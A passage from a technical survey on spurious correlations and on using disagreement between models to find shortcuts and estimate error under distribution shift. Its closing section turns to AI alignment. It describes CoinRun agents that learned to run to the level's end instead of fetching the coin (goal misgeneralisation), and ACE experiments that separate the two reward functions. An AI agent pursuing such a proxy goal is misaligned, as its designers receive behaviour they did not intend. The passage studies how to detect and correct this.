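where L₁ and L₂ are the two networks' losses on it. A cow on sand might have losses of 3.0 and 0.6, which gives a weight of 0.83. A cow on grass with losses of 0.02 and 0.18 gets a weight of 0.1.

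Later methods selected examples by disagreement instead of mistakes. SELF, from *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023), retrains only the last layer of a network, using examples on which the network disagrees with a version of itself from earlier in training. This worked better than using misclassified examples. JTT assumes that the early network does badly on the worst group and improves later. SELF also works if the early network does well on that group and gets worse as training continues, which happened on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. In both cases, the two versions disagree where the network changed its answer, so the user does not have to know which version was right.

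Han and Kim (2024) use a softer version of the same idea. They measure the disagreement between a deliberately biased model and each example's label, and sample examples more often when the model assigns their labels a lower probability.

These methods use disagreement to decide which labelled examples to give more weight. DivDis uses it to change what the hypotheses learn, and applies the penalty to unlabelled photos. DivDis can therefore work when the source data contain no conflicting photos, while the reweighting methods cannot, because they have no such examples to give more weight.

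### What each method needs

The table lists the information each method uses. "No" means the method can run without that information, though the results may be poor.

| Method | Group labels | Several environments | Conflicting source examples | Unlabelled target data | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | For all training data | No | Yes | No | No |
| IRM | No | Yes, labelled | In at least one environment | No | No |
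| DFR | For a small balanced set | No | Only in the balanced set | No | Only if the balanced set comes from the target |
| DANN, CORAL, MCD | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Self-training | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Co-training with built-in preferences | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Learning from Failure, JTT, SELF | For tuning | No | Yes | No | No |
| DivDis, D-BAT, ACE | No | No | No | Yes, with conflicting examples | A few, to choose a hypothesis |

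Kirichenko and colleagues point out that virtually all methods for spurious correlations, including those that train without group labels, tune their settings on validation data that has them. They argue that anyone who has such labels should also use them to improve the model, as DFR does.

### Nothing to reweight

Under a complete correlation, the background classifier labels every source photo correctly. Give the photos any weights w_i ≥ 0, and its weighted error is

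Σ_i w_i · 0 = 0

Reweighting the photos can't make the background classifier perform worse than the animal classifier, and neither can removing some of them, because the background still predicts the label perfectly in whatever remains. This limit applies to any method that only selects or reweights source examples, including the newest. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), for example, analyzes data in which the spurious attribute predicts the label for a share α > ½ of the examples. At α = 1, rebalancing those examples could not break the correlation.

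When every cow is on grass and every camel is on sand, each method fails for a different reason. JTT finds no errors to emphasise, or only photos that are difficult for some other reason. In Learning from Failure, as Pagliardini and colleagues explain, the second network finds no examples that contradict the first. In SELF, two versions of the network may disagree about a blurred photo, but there are no photos of cows on sand for them to disagree about. For Group DRO, the two conflicting groups are empty, and the remaining groups, "cow on grass" and "camel on sand", are the same as the two labels.

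Lee and colleagues ran JTT and Group DRO on their benchmarks without conflicting source examples. The table gives worst-group accuracy beside the earlier results for ordinary training and DivDis.

| Dataset | Guessing | Ordinary | JTT | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC | 50.0% | 7.0% | 26.5% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| CelebA-CC (open mouth and lipstick) | 50.0% | 57.0% | 51.2% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
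| CelebA-CC (attractive and smiling) | 50.0% | 41.1% | 59.8% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| MultiNLI-CC | 33.3% | 22.8% | 40.5% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

JTT and Group DRO still beat ordinary training in most cases, though neither did better than guessing on Waterbirds-CC. Reweighting the training examples leaves the background classifier's error at zero, but both reweighting and stronger regularisation can change which of the many zero-error functions training reaches.

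The comparison is very unequal, and Lee and colleagues present it as naive. DivDis had 16 target labels and unlabelled target examples in which the features predicted different labels, while the other two methods had neither. The table therefore shows how valuable that information is, but gives little evidence about whether DivDis makes the best use of it. Lee and colleagues' test of DFR with equal numbers of target labels, described earlier, is closer to a fair comparison, although DFR had no unlabelled photos there. Jain and colleagues' co-training used the same kinds of data as DivDis, apart from the labels for choosing a head, but nobody appears to have run the two on the same task.

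On MNIST-CIFAR, Lee and colleagues also varied how closely the source data resembled the uncorrelated target data. When the correlation in the source data was complete, ordinary training, JTT and Group DRO all stayed at 50% accuracy, while DivDis exceeded 75%. DivDis lost this advantage as the source data became more like the target data.

### When some conflicting examples are available

The standard versions of Waterbirds and CelebA contain training examples in which the spurious feature conflicts with the label, so methods that reweight such examples can use them. Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with published results for those methods. The table gives worst-group test accuracies, with rows for each dataset and each type of validation accuracy used to choose the settings.

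| Dataset and tuning | DivDis | JTT | Learning from Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, tuned on average | 81.0% | 62.5% | 44.1% |
| Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | 85.6% | 86.7% | 78.0% |
| CelebA, tuned on average | 55.0% | 40.6% | 24.4% |
| CelebA, tuned on worst group | 55.0% | 81.1% | 77.2% |

Tuning on the worst group requires group labels for the validation data. Without these labels, DivDis was well ahead of JTT on both datasets, but with them JTT was slightly ahead on Waterbirds and far ahead on CelebA. DivDis also trained on unlabelled target data, which JTT did not use, so the two methods did not have equal information even when tuned without group labels.

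CelebA probably suits DivDis badly because DivDis needs underspecified source data, which several different functions can fit, and gender alone doesn't fit CelebA's labels. According to the group sizes that Kirichenko and colleagues give, 44% of the portraits show women who are not blond, and a classifier that called every woman blond would be wrong about all of them. Gender is still a useful clue, since only 1% of the portraits show blond men, and a network can do well on average by neglecting them. But a head that used only gender would not fit the source data, so a second head has no pure gender classifier to disagree with. Lee and colleagues say that the heads will not differ usefully if only one function can reach a low training loss.

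In 2025, Daniels and colleagues tested ACE, DivDis and D-BAT on the standard Waterbirds dataset. Their results appear below, alongside those Kirichenko and colleagues report for methods that use group labels.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training in the same comparison | Additional information |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | 92.9% | 74.9% | Labels and groups of the validation set, for training and tuning |
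| Group DRO | 91.4% | 74.9% | Groups of the training and validation sets |
| JTT | 86.7% | 74.9% | Groups of the validation set, for tuning |
| ACE, bound of 0.5 | 70.9% | 51.1% | Unlabelled target photos; test labels to match heads to features |
| DivDis | 67.7% | 51.1% | The same |
| ACE, bound of 0.1 | 53.9% | 51.1% | The same |
| D-BAT | 33.1% | 51.1% | The same |

The difference between the methods is smaller than the 22-point gap between DFR and the better version of ACE, since the results of ordinary training already differed by 24 points between the two studies. DivDis scored between 81.0% and 85.6% in Lee and colleagues' experiments. Those scores are still below those of Group DRO and DFR, so a user who has group labels and some conflicting examples has little reason to prefer a diversification method on this dataset.

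In Daniels and colleagues' test, ACE's lead over DivDis is too small to mean much, because DivDis varied by about eight points between runs. ACE had a clearer advantage in separating the features. Its other head identified the background with 90.7% accuracy, compared with 72.9% for DivDis. This matters for using the disagreement itself, because a head that mixes bird and background will also disagree about photos in which the two do not conflict.

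D-BAT did worse than ordinary training, and its result varied by 23 points between runs. Daniels and colleagues think the first model caused this. Because bird and background conflicted in some of the source photos, the first model had probably learned a mixture of the two, and a second model trained to disagree with a mixture need not learn the bird. When they trained the first model on background labels, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy rose to 50.3% and its average accuracy rose from 60.2% to 89.6%. D-BAT may also have done worse because Daniels and colleagues kept the settings they had chosen for complete correlations. Pagliardini and colleagues, who tuned the method on the standard Waterbirds dataset, reported an average accuracy of 88.7%.

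A good result on Waterbirds may not carry over to other data. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared how a large set of methods performed on different benchmarks. Results on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated, and methods that did better on Waterbirds tended to do worse on NICO++, a collection of objects in varied contexts. Research on group-based methods also continues. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), for instance, replaces Group DRO's set of possible target distributions with a layered one designed for shifts in subgroups.

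### Tumours from another hospital

Camelyon17 has no planted shortcut. Methods that use unlabelled data can all train on tissue from other hospitals. Both diversification papers compare their results with an earlier benchmark study, and the table combines the figures. Pseudo-labelling, FixMatch and Noisy Student are forms of self-training. The last two also alter the images during training, so that the network learns to give the same answer for different versions of an image.

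| Method | Accuracy at the test hospital |
|---|---|
| Pseudo-labelling | 67.7% |
| DANN | 68.4% |
| FixMatch | 71.0% |
| CORAL | 77.9% |
| Noisy Student | 86.7% |
| D-BAT, unlabelled images from the validation hospital | 88.8% |
| DivDis, unlabelled images from the validation hospital | 90.4% |
| D-BAT, unlabelled images from the test hospital | 93.1% |

The two results with images from the validation hospital are the right ones to compare, and their difference is within the variation between runs. Both are a few points above Noisy Student and far above the simpler forms of self-training. Pagliardini and colleagues' ordinary network scored 80.3%, so pseudo-labelling, DANN, FixMatch and CORAL may have done no better than training without the unlabelled images.

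Some of DivDis and D-BAT's lead over self-training may come from selection, because they use extra labels to choose the better of two hypotheses, while self-training produces only one network. Training two Noisy Student networks differently and using the same labels to choose between them would show how much of the lead is due to disagreement.

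## When does disagreement reveal how wrong a model is?

Measuring accuracy on Camelyon17 required labelled tissue from the test hospital. A hospital that installs a classifier usually has plenty of images but no labels, and it may care more about how often the classifier will be wrong than about which features it uses. Several methods use the disagreement rate between models on unlabelled target data as an estimate of the error rate. These methods produce a single number for the whole target set and don't require anyone to choose between the models afterwards.

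### An error rate without labels

If two networks are each wrong on a share ε of test images, their disagreement rate can be anything from 0, when they make identical mistakes, to 2ε, when they never err on the same image. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) trained pairs of networks on separate training sets and found that the rate was close to ε. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found nearly the same result when both networks used the same training data and differed only in random seed. The table gives averages for networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

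| What differed between the two runs | Error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training images | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Disagreement also followed the small changes in error that came from altering a network's width, depth or batch size. Jiang and colleagues call the pattern the generalisation disagreement equality. For two random training runs h and h′, it states that

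E[disagreement rate of h and h′] = E[error rate of h]

They prove that this holds if the ensemble is calibrated on the test data. Here, the ensemble's probability for a label is the share of training runs that predict it. Calibration means that, among all photos that a share q of the runs label "cow", a share q show cows.

With two labels, the proof takes a few lines. Consider all the photos that a share q of the runs call "cow" and the rest call "camel". Two random runs give different answers to such a photo with probability

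q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

By calibration, a share q of these photos show cows, and a random run gets each of them wrong with probability 1 − q. The remaining 1 − q show camels, and a random run gets each of those wrong with probability q. The average error is therefore also q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q. Since the disagreement and error rates match for every q, they match for the whole test set.

At q = 0.8, the error and disagreement rates both average 32%. A random run is wrong about each cow in this group 20% of the time and about each camel 80% of the time, but the disagreement rate is 32% for every animal. Disagreement can therefore give the right error rate for a set of photos without showing which photos the model gets wrong.

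If the ensemble is not perfectly calibrated, the gap between expected disagreement and expected error is at most the calibration error, which is the sum of the mismatches over all values of q. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the gap was 1 to 3 percentage points and the bound was 4 to 10 points.

### The trouble with assuming calibration

The theorem allows the test data to come from a different distribution, as long as the ensemble is calibrated on it. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that this condition makes the argument circular. Checking calibration on the test data requires labels, and anyone who has those can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper after Kirsch and Gal circulated a draft.

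Kirsch and Gal also simplify the theorem. If p_k is the share of runs that predict class k, the expected disagreement on an example is 1 − Σ_k p_k². This is the uncertainty score U that Abe and colleagues used, applied to the runs' votes. It is also the expected error rate if the true labels follow the ensemble's probabilities. The theorem therefore means that a calibrated ensemble correctly predicts its own error rate, which is also true of a single calibrated network.

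To see whether calibration holds under distribution shift, Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10. Calibration worsened as they included images with more disagreement, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. Error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, so calibration did not explain the link on these data.

Jiang and colleagues had mixed results under larger shifts. They used PACS, which contains photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes, and trained networks on one style at a time. For pretrained networks, disagreement roughly equalled error in all but three of the twelve combinations of training and test style. The exceptions were training on photos and testing on cartoons or sketches, and training on sketches and testing on photos.

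### When every run learns the background

The equality fails if two cow classifiers share a shortcut. On the balanced target set of 1,000 photos, two classifiers that rely on the background never disagree, but each is wrong on 50% of the photos. Both call every animal on sand a camel, so q for "cow" is 0 on those photos, although half of the animals are cows. This failure can't be detected on held-out source photos, where the classifiers are perfectly calibrated, never disagree and make no mistakes.

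Real training runs may not all learn the same feature. Let a share s of the runs learn the background and the rest learn the animal. On a conflicting photo, two random runs then disagree with probability 2s(1 − s), and a random run is wrong with probability s. At a mix rate m, this gives

expected disagreement = 2ms(1 − s)

expected error = ms

These are equal only if s is 0 or ½. For the balanced set, where m = 0.5, the values are:

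| Runs that learn the background | Expected disagreement | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 9% | 5% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 90% | 9% | 45% |
| 100% | 0% | 50% |

An ensemble with a disagreement rate of 9% can have an error of 5% or 45%. The cases in the last two rows are a realistic danger because simplicity bias often makes nearly all the members of an ordinary ensemble rely on the same feature.

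### Looking for mistakes one example at a time

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tests detectors for cases in which two probes agree but are both wrong. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal representation. The best detector that needed no labels used the margin, the distance between the probes' outputs and the boundary between the two answers. Its AUC was 0.705 and 0.773 for two kinds of probe. Detectors trained on labels from other datasets did worse, at 0.641 and 0.657, while those trained on labels from the target data scored 0.824 and 0.728.

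A small margin indicates low confidence, so this kind of detector should work best on low-confidence mistakes. Two classifiers that rely on the background would confidently label a cow on sand as a camel, with the same margins as for a real camel on sand.

Other work tries to predict disagreement without running several models. In *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) found each ImageNet photo's 50 nearest neighbours in the representations of several large pretrained image models. Two models represent a photo similarly if they place it among the same neighbours. The researchers then trained a small network to predict this overlap from one model's representation alone. Its predictions correlated with the measured overlap at 0.70 to 0.77 for six different models, so the differences between these models vary from photo to photo in a regular way.

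Such a predictor could flag unusual inputs using only the compute needed to run one model. But it estimates differences in representation rather than error, and it cannot be more informative than the comparison it imitates. If every model in the comparison grouped animals by background, the predictor would learn to predict agreement about cows on sand.

### Agreement on the line

A different approach drops the assumption that disagreement equals error and uses a trend across many models instead. Miller and colleagues had found that on many shifts, models with higher source accuracy also have higher target accuracy, and that the points for different models lie close to a straight line. The axes need a probit scale, which replaces an accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The line is then

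Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b

Finding a and b this way requires target labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the agreement between pairs of neural networks often follows almost the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a user can fit a and b to the pairs' agreement and then apply them to each network's source accuracy to estimate its target accuracy.

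For CIFAR-10 photos with artificial fog, for instance, the agreement line has a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. A network with 95% source accuracy has a probit value of 1.645. The agreement line maps this to 1.19, which corresponds to 88.3% accuracy in fog. The line fitted to true accuracies gives 87.4%.

Baek and colleagues got better estimates with a second version, ALine-D, which also uses how often each particular network agrees with the others on target data. Every pair of networks provides one equation. The average of their two unknown target accuracies, on the probit scale, should equal

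Φ⁻¹(target agreement) + a · [average Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) − Φ⁻¹(source agreement)]

Three or more networks give enough equations to solve for each network's accuracy. The table gives the average error of the estimates in percentage points. The confidence method estimates accuracy as the share of predictions whose confidence is above a threshold chosen on source data, and the last column uses agreement as the accuracy estimate.

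| Target data | ALine-D | Confidence threshold | Plain agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (newly collected photos) | 1.11 | 1.21 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 1.45 | 1.78 | 3.47 |
| Satellite images from other years and regions | 1.30 | 1.53 | 8.99 |
| Cell images from other laboratory batches | 0.27 | 2.97 | 8.69 |
| Camelyon17 | 5.47 | 11.93 | 6.79 |
| Wildlife photos from other cameras | 4.95 | 12.12 | 7.35 |

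The method can use versions of one network saved during a single training run instead of hundreds of separate networks. When Baek and colleagues did this, the average error was 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on a newly collected version of ImageNet.

The last two rows of the table are the known exceptions. On Camelyon17, a straight line explained only 26% of the variation in accuracy and 23% of the variation in agreement. In these cases, the lack of a line in the agreement data was a sign that the estimates would be poor, which is an advantage over methods that give no sign of when they fail. The accuracy and agreement lines also matched only for neural networks. For random forests, linear models and several other kinds of classifier, agreement often followed a line too, but a different one from accuracy.

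*Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023) analyses random-feature models theoretically and does not predict a line for pairs that share the same random first layer. A more general explanation is still missing. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) points out that neither the equality nor the line comes with conditions that guarantee separately trained models will agree.

The warning can also fail when all the classifiers rely on the same shortcut. Suppose several classifiers of varying quality respond only to the background, and half the photos in a balanced target set show grass, as in the source data. Each pair of classifiers then agrees as often on target photos as on source photos. The agreement data form a perfect line with a = 1 and b = 0, so a classifier with 95% source accuracy gets an estimate of 95%. Its real accuracy on the target set is 50%, like every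 other classifier's. The line for accuracy is therefore flat, but detecting this requires target labels.

### A test on 29 datasets

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten ways to predict performance after a shift, using 1,444 trained models and 29 target datasets. It scored each method by the rank correlation between predicted and true accuracy, which is 1 if the method ranks the models perfectly and 0 if its ranking is unrelated to the true one. The method based on agreement-on-the-line scored above 0.7 on 20 of the datasets, more than any other method.

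| Target data | Agreement | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photos) | 0.996 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 0.991 | 0.951 |
| NICO++ (objects in new surroundings) | 0.932 | 0.970 |
| Waterbirds, waterbirds on land only | 0.473 | 0.219 |
| CelebA, blond men only | 0.162 | 0.392 |
| CheXpert chest X-rays, worst group only | −0.530 | 0.052 |
| Camelyon17 | −0.637 | 0.296 |

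On average across the ten methods, the three datasets with a known spurious correlation were the hardest of the 29. On chest X-rays, the agreement method tended to rank worse models above better ones. Yu and colleagues suggest overconfidence as the cause. Ordinary networks, for example, have learned to associate blond hair with women, so they are confidently wrong about blond men.

Each of these three target sets contains only one label, which might by itself make prediction harder. But when Yu and colleagues tested the agreement method on each class of PACS separately, the correlation stayed between 0.68 and 0.92, so the spurious correlation is the more likely explanation. They trained only 30 models for each of the three datasets, so the exact figures are less certain than the overall pattern. Agreement still worked well on NICO++, where backgrounds also change. A new background does little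 harm if the models have not learned to rely on the old one.

In the benchmark, a high correlation did not require good calibration. The correlation was 0.979 on the cell images, where the models were badly calibrated, and 0.926 on artistic versions of ImageNet objects, where calibration was much better. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives calibration as a sufficient condition for disagreement to equal error. Ranking models correctly requires much less. A method that overestimated every model's accuracy by 20 points would still have a perfect rank correlation, so a high correlation doesn't mean that a hospital could trust the predicted accuracy.

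### Training a critic to find the worst case

Ordinary training runs may not differ enough, so one can train a critic, a second model trained to agree with the first on source data and disagree with it on target data. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) uses such a critic to derive an upper bound on the first model's error on target data. The derivation is similar to D-BAT's, but its purpose is to evaluate an existing model.

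Let D_S(f, c) and D_T(f, c) be the shares of source and target examples on which model f and critic c disagree. The disagreement discrepancy is the difference:

Δ(f, c) = D_T(f, c) − D_S(f, c)

The error of f is its disagreement with the true labelling y*, so by definition

target error of f = source error of f + Δ(f, y*)

Nobody can calculate Δ(f, y*) without target labels. But if some critic c has a discrepancy at least as large, then

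target error of f ≤ source error of f + Δ(f, c)

and everything on the right can be estimated from labelled source data and unlabelled target data. The full bound adds a term for the chance variation in finite samples.

The word "almost" in the title refers to the assumption that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labelling. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that this is plausible because the critic is trained to differ from this particular model as much as possible, while the true labels were not chosen in response to the model. In their experiments, the critic is a new linear layer on top of the model's frozen features.

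On the balanced target set, the bound is 50% for either cow classifier, as with D-BAT. The background classifier's real error is also 50%, which two ordinary runs did not reveal. The animal classifier has the same bound but makes no errors, so a high bound doesn't show that a model is bad.

The bound's usefulness depends on how flexible the critic is. A very flexible critic might distinguish the target photos from the source photos and flip all its predictions on the target, which gives a bound of 100% for any model that is perfect on source data. A critic that is too limited is more dangerous. If the frozen features contain no information about the animal, a linear critic can't separate cows on sand from camels on sand, so the discrepancy it finds and the background classifier's bound will both be near zero. Kirichenko and colleagues' retraining results on Waterbirds suggest that the features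 usually retain the necessary information, but this may not hold for other datasets.

### Losses that miss some of the disagreement

Training a critic also requires a smooth loss, because gradient-based training cannot directly maximise the number of disagreements. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* proves that two common losses can fail to maximise disagreement when there are more than two classes. When this happens, the critic's discrepancy and the resulting error bound are both too small.

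The difficulty arises on examples that occur in both source and target data. Consider a kind of photo that is 0.8 times as common in the source data as in the target data, which the model labels "cow" and for which the other labels are "camel" and "horse". A critic that disagrees about it loses 0.8 on the source side for every 1 that it gains on the target side, so disagreeing is worth 0.2. One of the common losses rewards disagreement by raising the probability of every other label equally. Combined with the ordinary loss on source data, it is lowest when the critic's probabilities are

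cow 0.44, camel 0.28, horse 0.28

The critic's top answer is still "cow", so it agrees with the model and the 0.2 is missed. The loss Rosenfeld and Garg used also fails on this photo. The first loss has this problem with photos whose source frequency is between 1/(K − 1) and 1 times their target frequency, where K is the number of classes. With 11 classes, the range is 0.1 to 1 times the target frequency.

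The proposed replacement is

−log(1 − p_y)

where p_y is the critic's probability for the model's label y. It penalises that probability and leaves the critic free to divide the rest among the other labels. In the example, the critic can now give "cow" 0.44 and "camel" 0.56, and so disagree.

The paper also presents a proof that, with unlimited data, minimising this loss always yields the largest possible discrepancy. The same example seems to contradict it. The new loss fixes the probability of "cow" at 0.44 but does not depend on how the remaining 0.56 is split, so the wrong critic from before, which gives 0.28 to each of the other labels, has the same loss as the right one. With two classes, the problem disappears and all three losses are the same.

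The replacement loss did better in experiments, giving a larger discrepancy than Rosenfeld and Garg's loss in almost 80% of 130 combinations of model and shift from 11 image benchmarks. In another test, an attacker altered target images to push the real error above the bound. The new loss gave the largest discrepancy of the three losses in 87.5% of cases without an attack, and in every case where the attacker had altered half the images.

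A better loss did not make the bounds fully reliable. Users can choose how often a bound may fail, such as 5% of the time. When they set this rate low, the bounds from both losses failed more often than allowed. The assumption about the critic may be wrong in those cases, and better optimisation cannot fix that.

### Detecting a harmful shift

A hospital may need only a warning that a shift in its data is harming its model's predictions. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg et al., 2022) introduces Detectron, which trains critic models to disagree with the deployed model on a small batch of unlabelled target examples while still fitting the source data. It then compares their disagreement rate with the rate expected on a batch of new source examples. Fitting the source labels limits how much a critic can disagree on familiar data. If the critics can disagree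 much more on the target batch, the test reports a harmful shift.

*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* repeats the test with the new loss on records of heart patients. The labels are five levels of disease severity, and the critics are boosted decision trees. The table gives the AUC for telling shifted batches from ordinary ones.

| Target examples in the batch | Original loss | New loss |
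|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.908 |
| 20 | 0.913 | 0.984 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 1.000 |

Twenty unlabelled records were therefore enough for a very good alarm on this dataset. However, the alarm detects whether a critic can disagree with the deployed model, which can happen without any loss of accuracy. If the deployed model relies on the animal and cows begin to appear on sand, a critic can use the background to disagree with it, and the test may report a shift that doesn't make the model less accurate.

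### Changes that leave disagreement unchanged

*Nothing to Disagree About* describes an ensemble whose members had almost no way to respond to the change. Its three world models predict how a T-shaped block will move when a simulated robot arm pushes it. Each model receives the arm's position and velocity, along with features from the same frozen image network, but must infer the block's motion from the image features. A separate readout converts the predicted features into a block position, so disagreement can be compared with the error in that position.

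For one-step predictions in familiar conditions, disagreement was a fair guide to difficulty, with a rank correlation of 0.56 with the physical error. The correlation fell to 0.22 when the models predicted 15 steps ahead from their own earlier predictions. The study then changed the simulated world partway through and compared one-step predictions with those for an identical run without the change:

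| Change | Physical error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 times as high | 0.77 times as high |
| High friction between arm and block | 1.45 times | 1.07 times |
| Sudden shove, at the moment it happens | 11.2 times | 1.00 times |

Changing the lighting, which has no effect on how the block moves, raised disagreement by 13%, more than any physical change did. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of runs with a slippery floor.

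The shove could not affect disagreement because it was not yet visible in the images that the models received. The slippery floor was visible, since a small classifier could detect it from the frozen features of three successive images with an AUC of 0.77, but the predictors did not use this information. Replacing the two earlier images with copies of the current one, which removed all trace of motion, hardly changed the prediction error. Replacing them with images from a different scene raised the error by 6% to 65%.

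The training data may explain this. On the normal floor, the block moves only while the arm pushes it, so the current image and the arm's action nearly determine what comes next. Friction also never varied. A model could therefore predict the training data well without learning to use the block's motion, just as a classifier can fit the source photos without learning to recognise a cow. All three members had learned to ignore that motion, so more random starts would probably not have helped.

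The study tested one task and one model design, and the ensemble members received only about 5% as much training as the published model. The published model also ignored the block's motion, so undertraining is unlikely to be the cause. By contrast, the gap between a prediction and the image that arrived a moment later roughly doubled on the slippery floor. A robot can measure this gap without labels, but only after it has acted.

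### Conditions for each estimate

The methods need different things to be true of the target data, and unlabelled examples can confirm only some of them.

| Estimate | What has to hold | What a user can check without target labels |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate as the error rate | Training runs vary in the features they learn, and their combined votes are calibrated on the target data | Calibration on source data only |
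| Agreement-on-the-line | Neural networks whose accuracy and agreement follow the same line | Whether agreement follows a line |
| Bound from a critic | The critic differs from the model at least as much as the true labelling does | Whether another critic or loss finds a larger discrepancy |
| Detectron | The critic can use features that register the change | How often the alarm goes off on new source data |

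All four estimates can miss a shortcut if none of the models, including the critic, can use the feature that contradicts it. A few target labels can reveal the shortcut even then. On the balanced target set, a background classifier has about a 0.1% chance of getting all ten randomly chosen photos right, so ten labels would almost certainly expose it. Estimating the error rate precisely takes more labels. With 100 random labels, an estimate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points, several times the average error of ALine-D on the shifts where its assumption holds.

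## Has disagreement helped with problems in AI alignment?

AI alignment aims to make AI systems pursue the goals that their designers intend. It often runs into a version of the cows and camels problem, in which a simpler goal, or proxy, may earn exactly the same reward as the intended one throughout training. The two goals may lead to different behavior only after deployment, when mistakes can do harm and correct labels may be hard to get. If hypotheses agree about the rewarded examples but disagree about new ones, designers could use that disagreement as a warning that the training data fit more than one goal.

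### A coin at the right-hand end

The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always against the wall at the right-hand end, and rewarded them for reaching it. In test levels with the coin in a random place, agents often missed it and went on to the end of the level.

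This is called goal misgeneralisation: an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them for the wrong goal. Let π be the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. Let π_coin be the best policy for getting the coin and π_right the best policy for reaching the right-hand end. Then

- in the training levels, π ≈ π_coin ≈ π_right;
- in the new levels, π ≈ π_right, which now differs from π_coin.

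The correlation between the coin and the right-hand end is complete in the training levels, so their reward data cannot separate the two goals.

The agents did not ignore the coin altogether. The 2021 study estimated how often an agent would miss the coin if it ignored it, and the real agents missed it less often. Failures also became rarer when some training levels had randomly placed coins. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the training levels was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere. Varying the training data is therefore a good solution in CoinRun, but designers have to know which two things to separate.

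### Two reward functions and one question

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to solve the problem without any reward information from the new levels. They used ACE, which trains hypotheses to disagree on a limited share of unlabelled examples. Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, develops ACE, which was proprietary at the time.

The hypotheses in this experiment were reward functions, which judge whether a situation deserves a reward, rather than policies for playing the game. The procedure had four steps:

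1. The agent collected rewarded and unrewarded situations from ordinary training levels. Each example combined the last two images with a bar whose shade of grey showed the agent's action.
2. It explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mainly right, and saved the images from the first 50 time steps without receiving any reward information.
3. ACE compared the two sets of examples and produced two reward functions. One rewarded reaching the right-hand end and the other rewarded getting the coin.
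4. A person looked at one high-scoring image for each function and chose the correct one. The agent then trained for 100,000 time steps on levels with randomly placed coins, using the chosen function as its reward.

Armstrong and colleagues also trained a "prudent" agent that maximised the average of the two functions, so no human had to choose between them. The table shows how often each agent got a randomly placed coin.

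| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Random choice among three rightward moves | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% |
| ACE agent with one human choice | 71.70% |

The standard agent did only 3.6 points better than random rightward movement, while the ACE agent did 16.2 points better. In one level, both agents jumped over the coin. The ACE agent then went back for it, but the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

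Armstrong and colleagues tested the standard and ACE agents on 50,000 levels, so luck in the choice of levels cannot explain the gap. However, they did not report how much the results varied between training runs. Unlike the standard agent, the ACE agent had also practised on levels with randomly placed coins. Training another agent on those levels with the "go right" reward would have shown how much of the gain came from the better goal. It is also unclear why the ACE agent still failed in 28% of levels. Some failures may have been ordinary deaths that an agent trained on the same levels with the true reward would also suffer.

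### Extending a concept to new situations

Armstrong regards CoinRun as a small case of a much larger problem, concept extrapolation. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an AXRP podcast interview by Daniel Filan, Armstrong observes that goals depend on concepts, which can break down when the world or a system's understanding of it changes. Armstrong calls this breakdown model splintering. Concept extrapolation means carrying the old concept over to the new situation.

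Sometimes there is only one sensible way to do that. A car in a new colour, for example, is still a car. In other cases there are several. The everyday idea of temperature became one concept in physics and another in the study of how people feel heat and cold.

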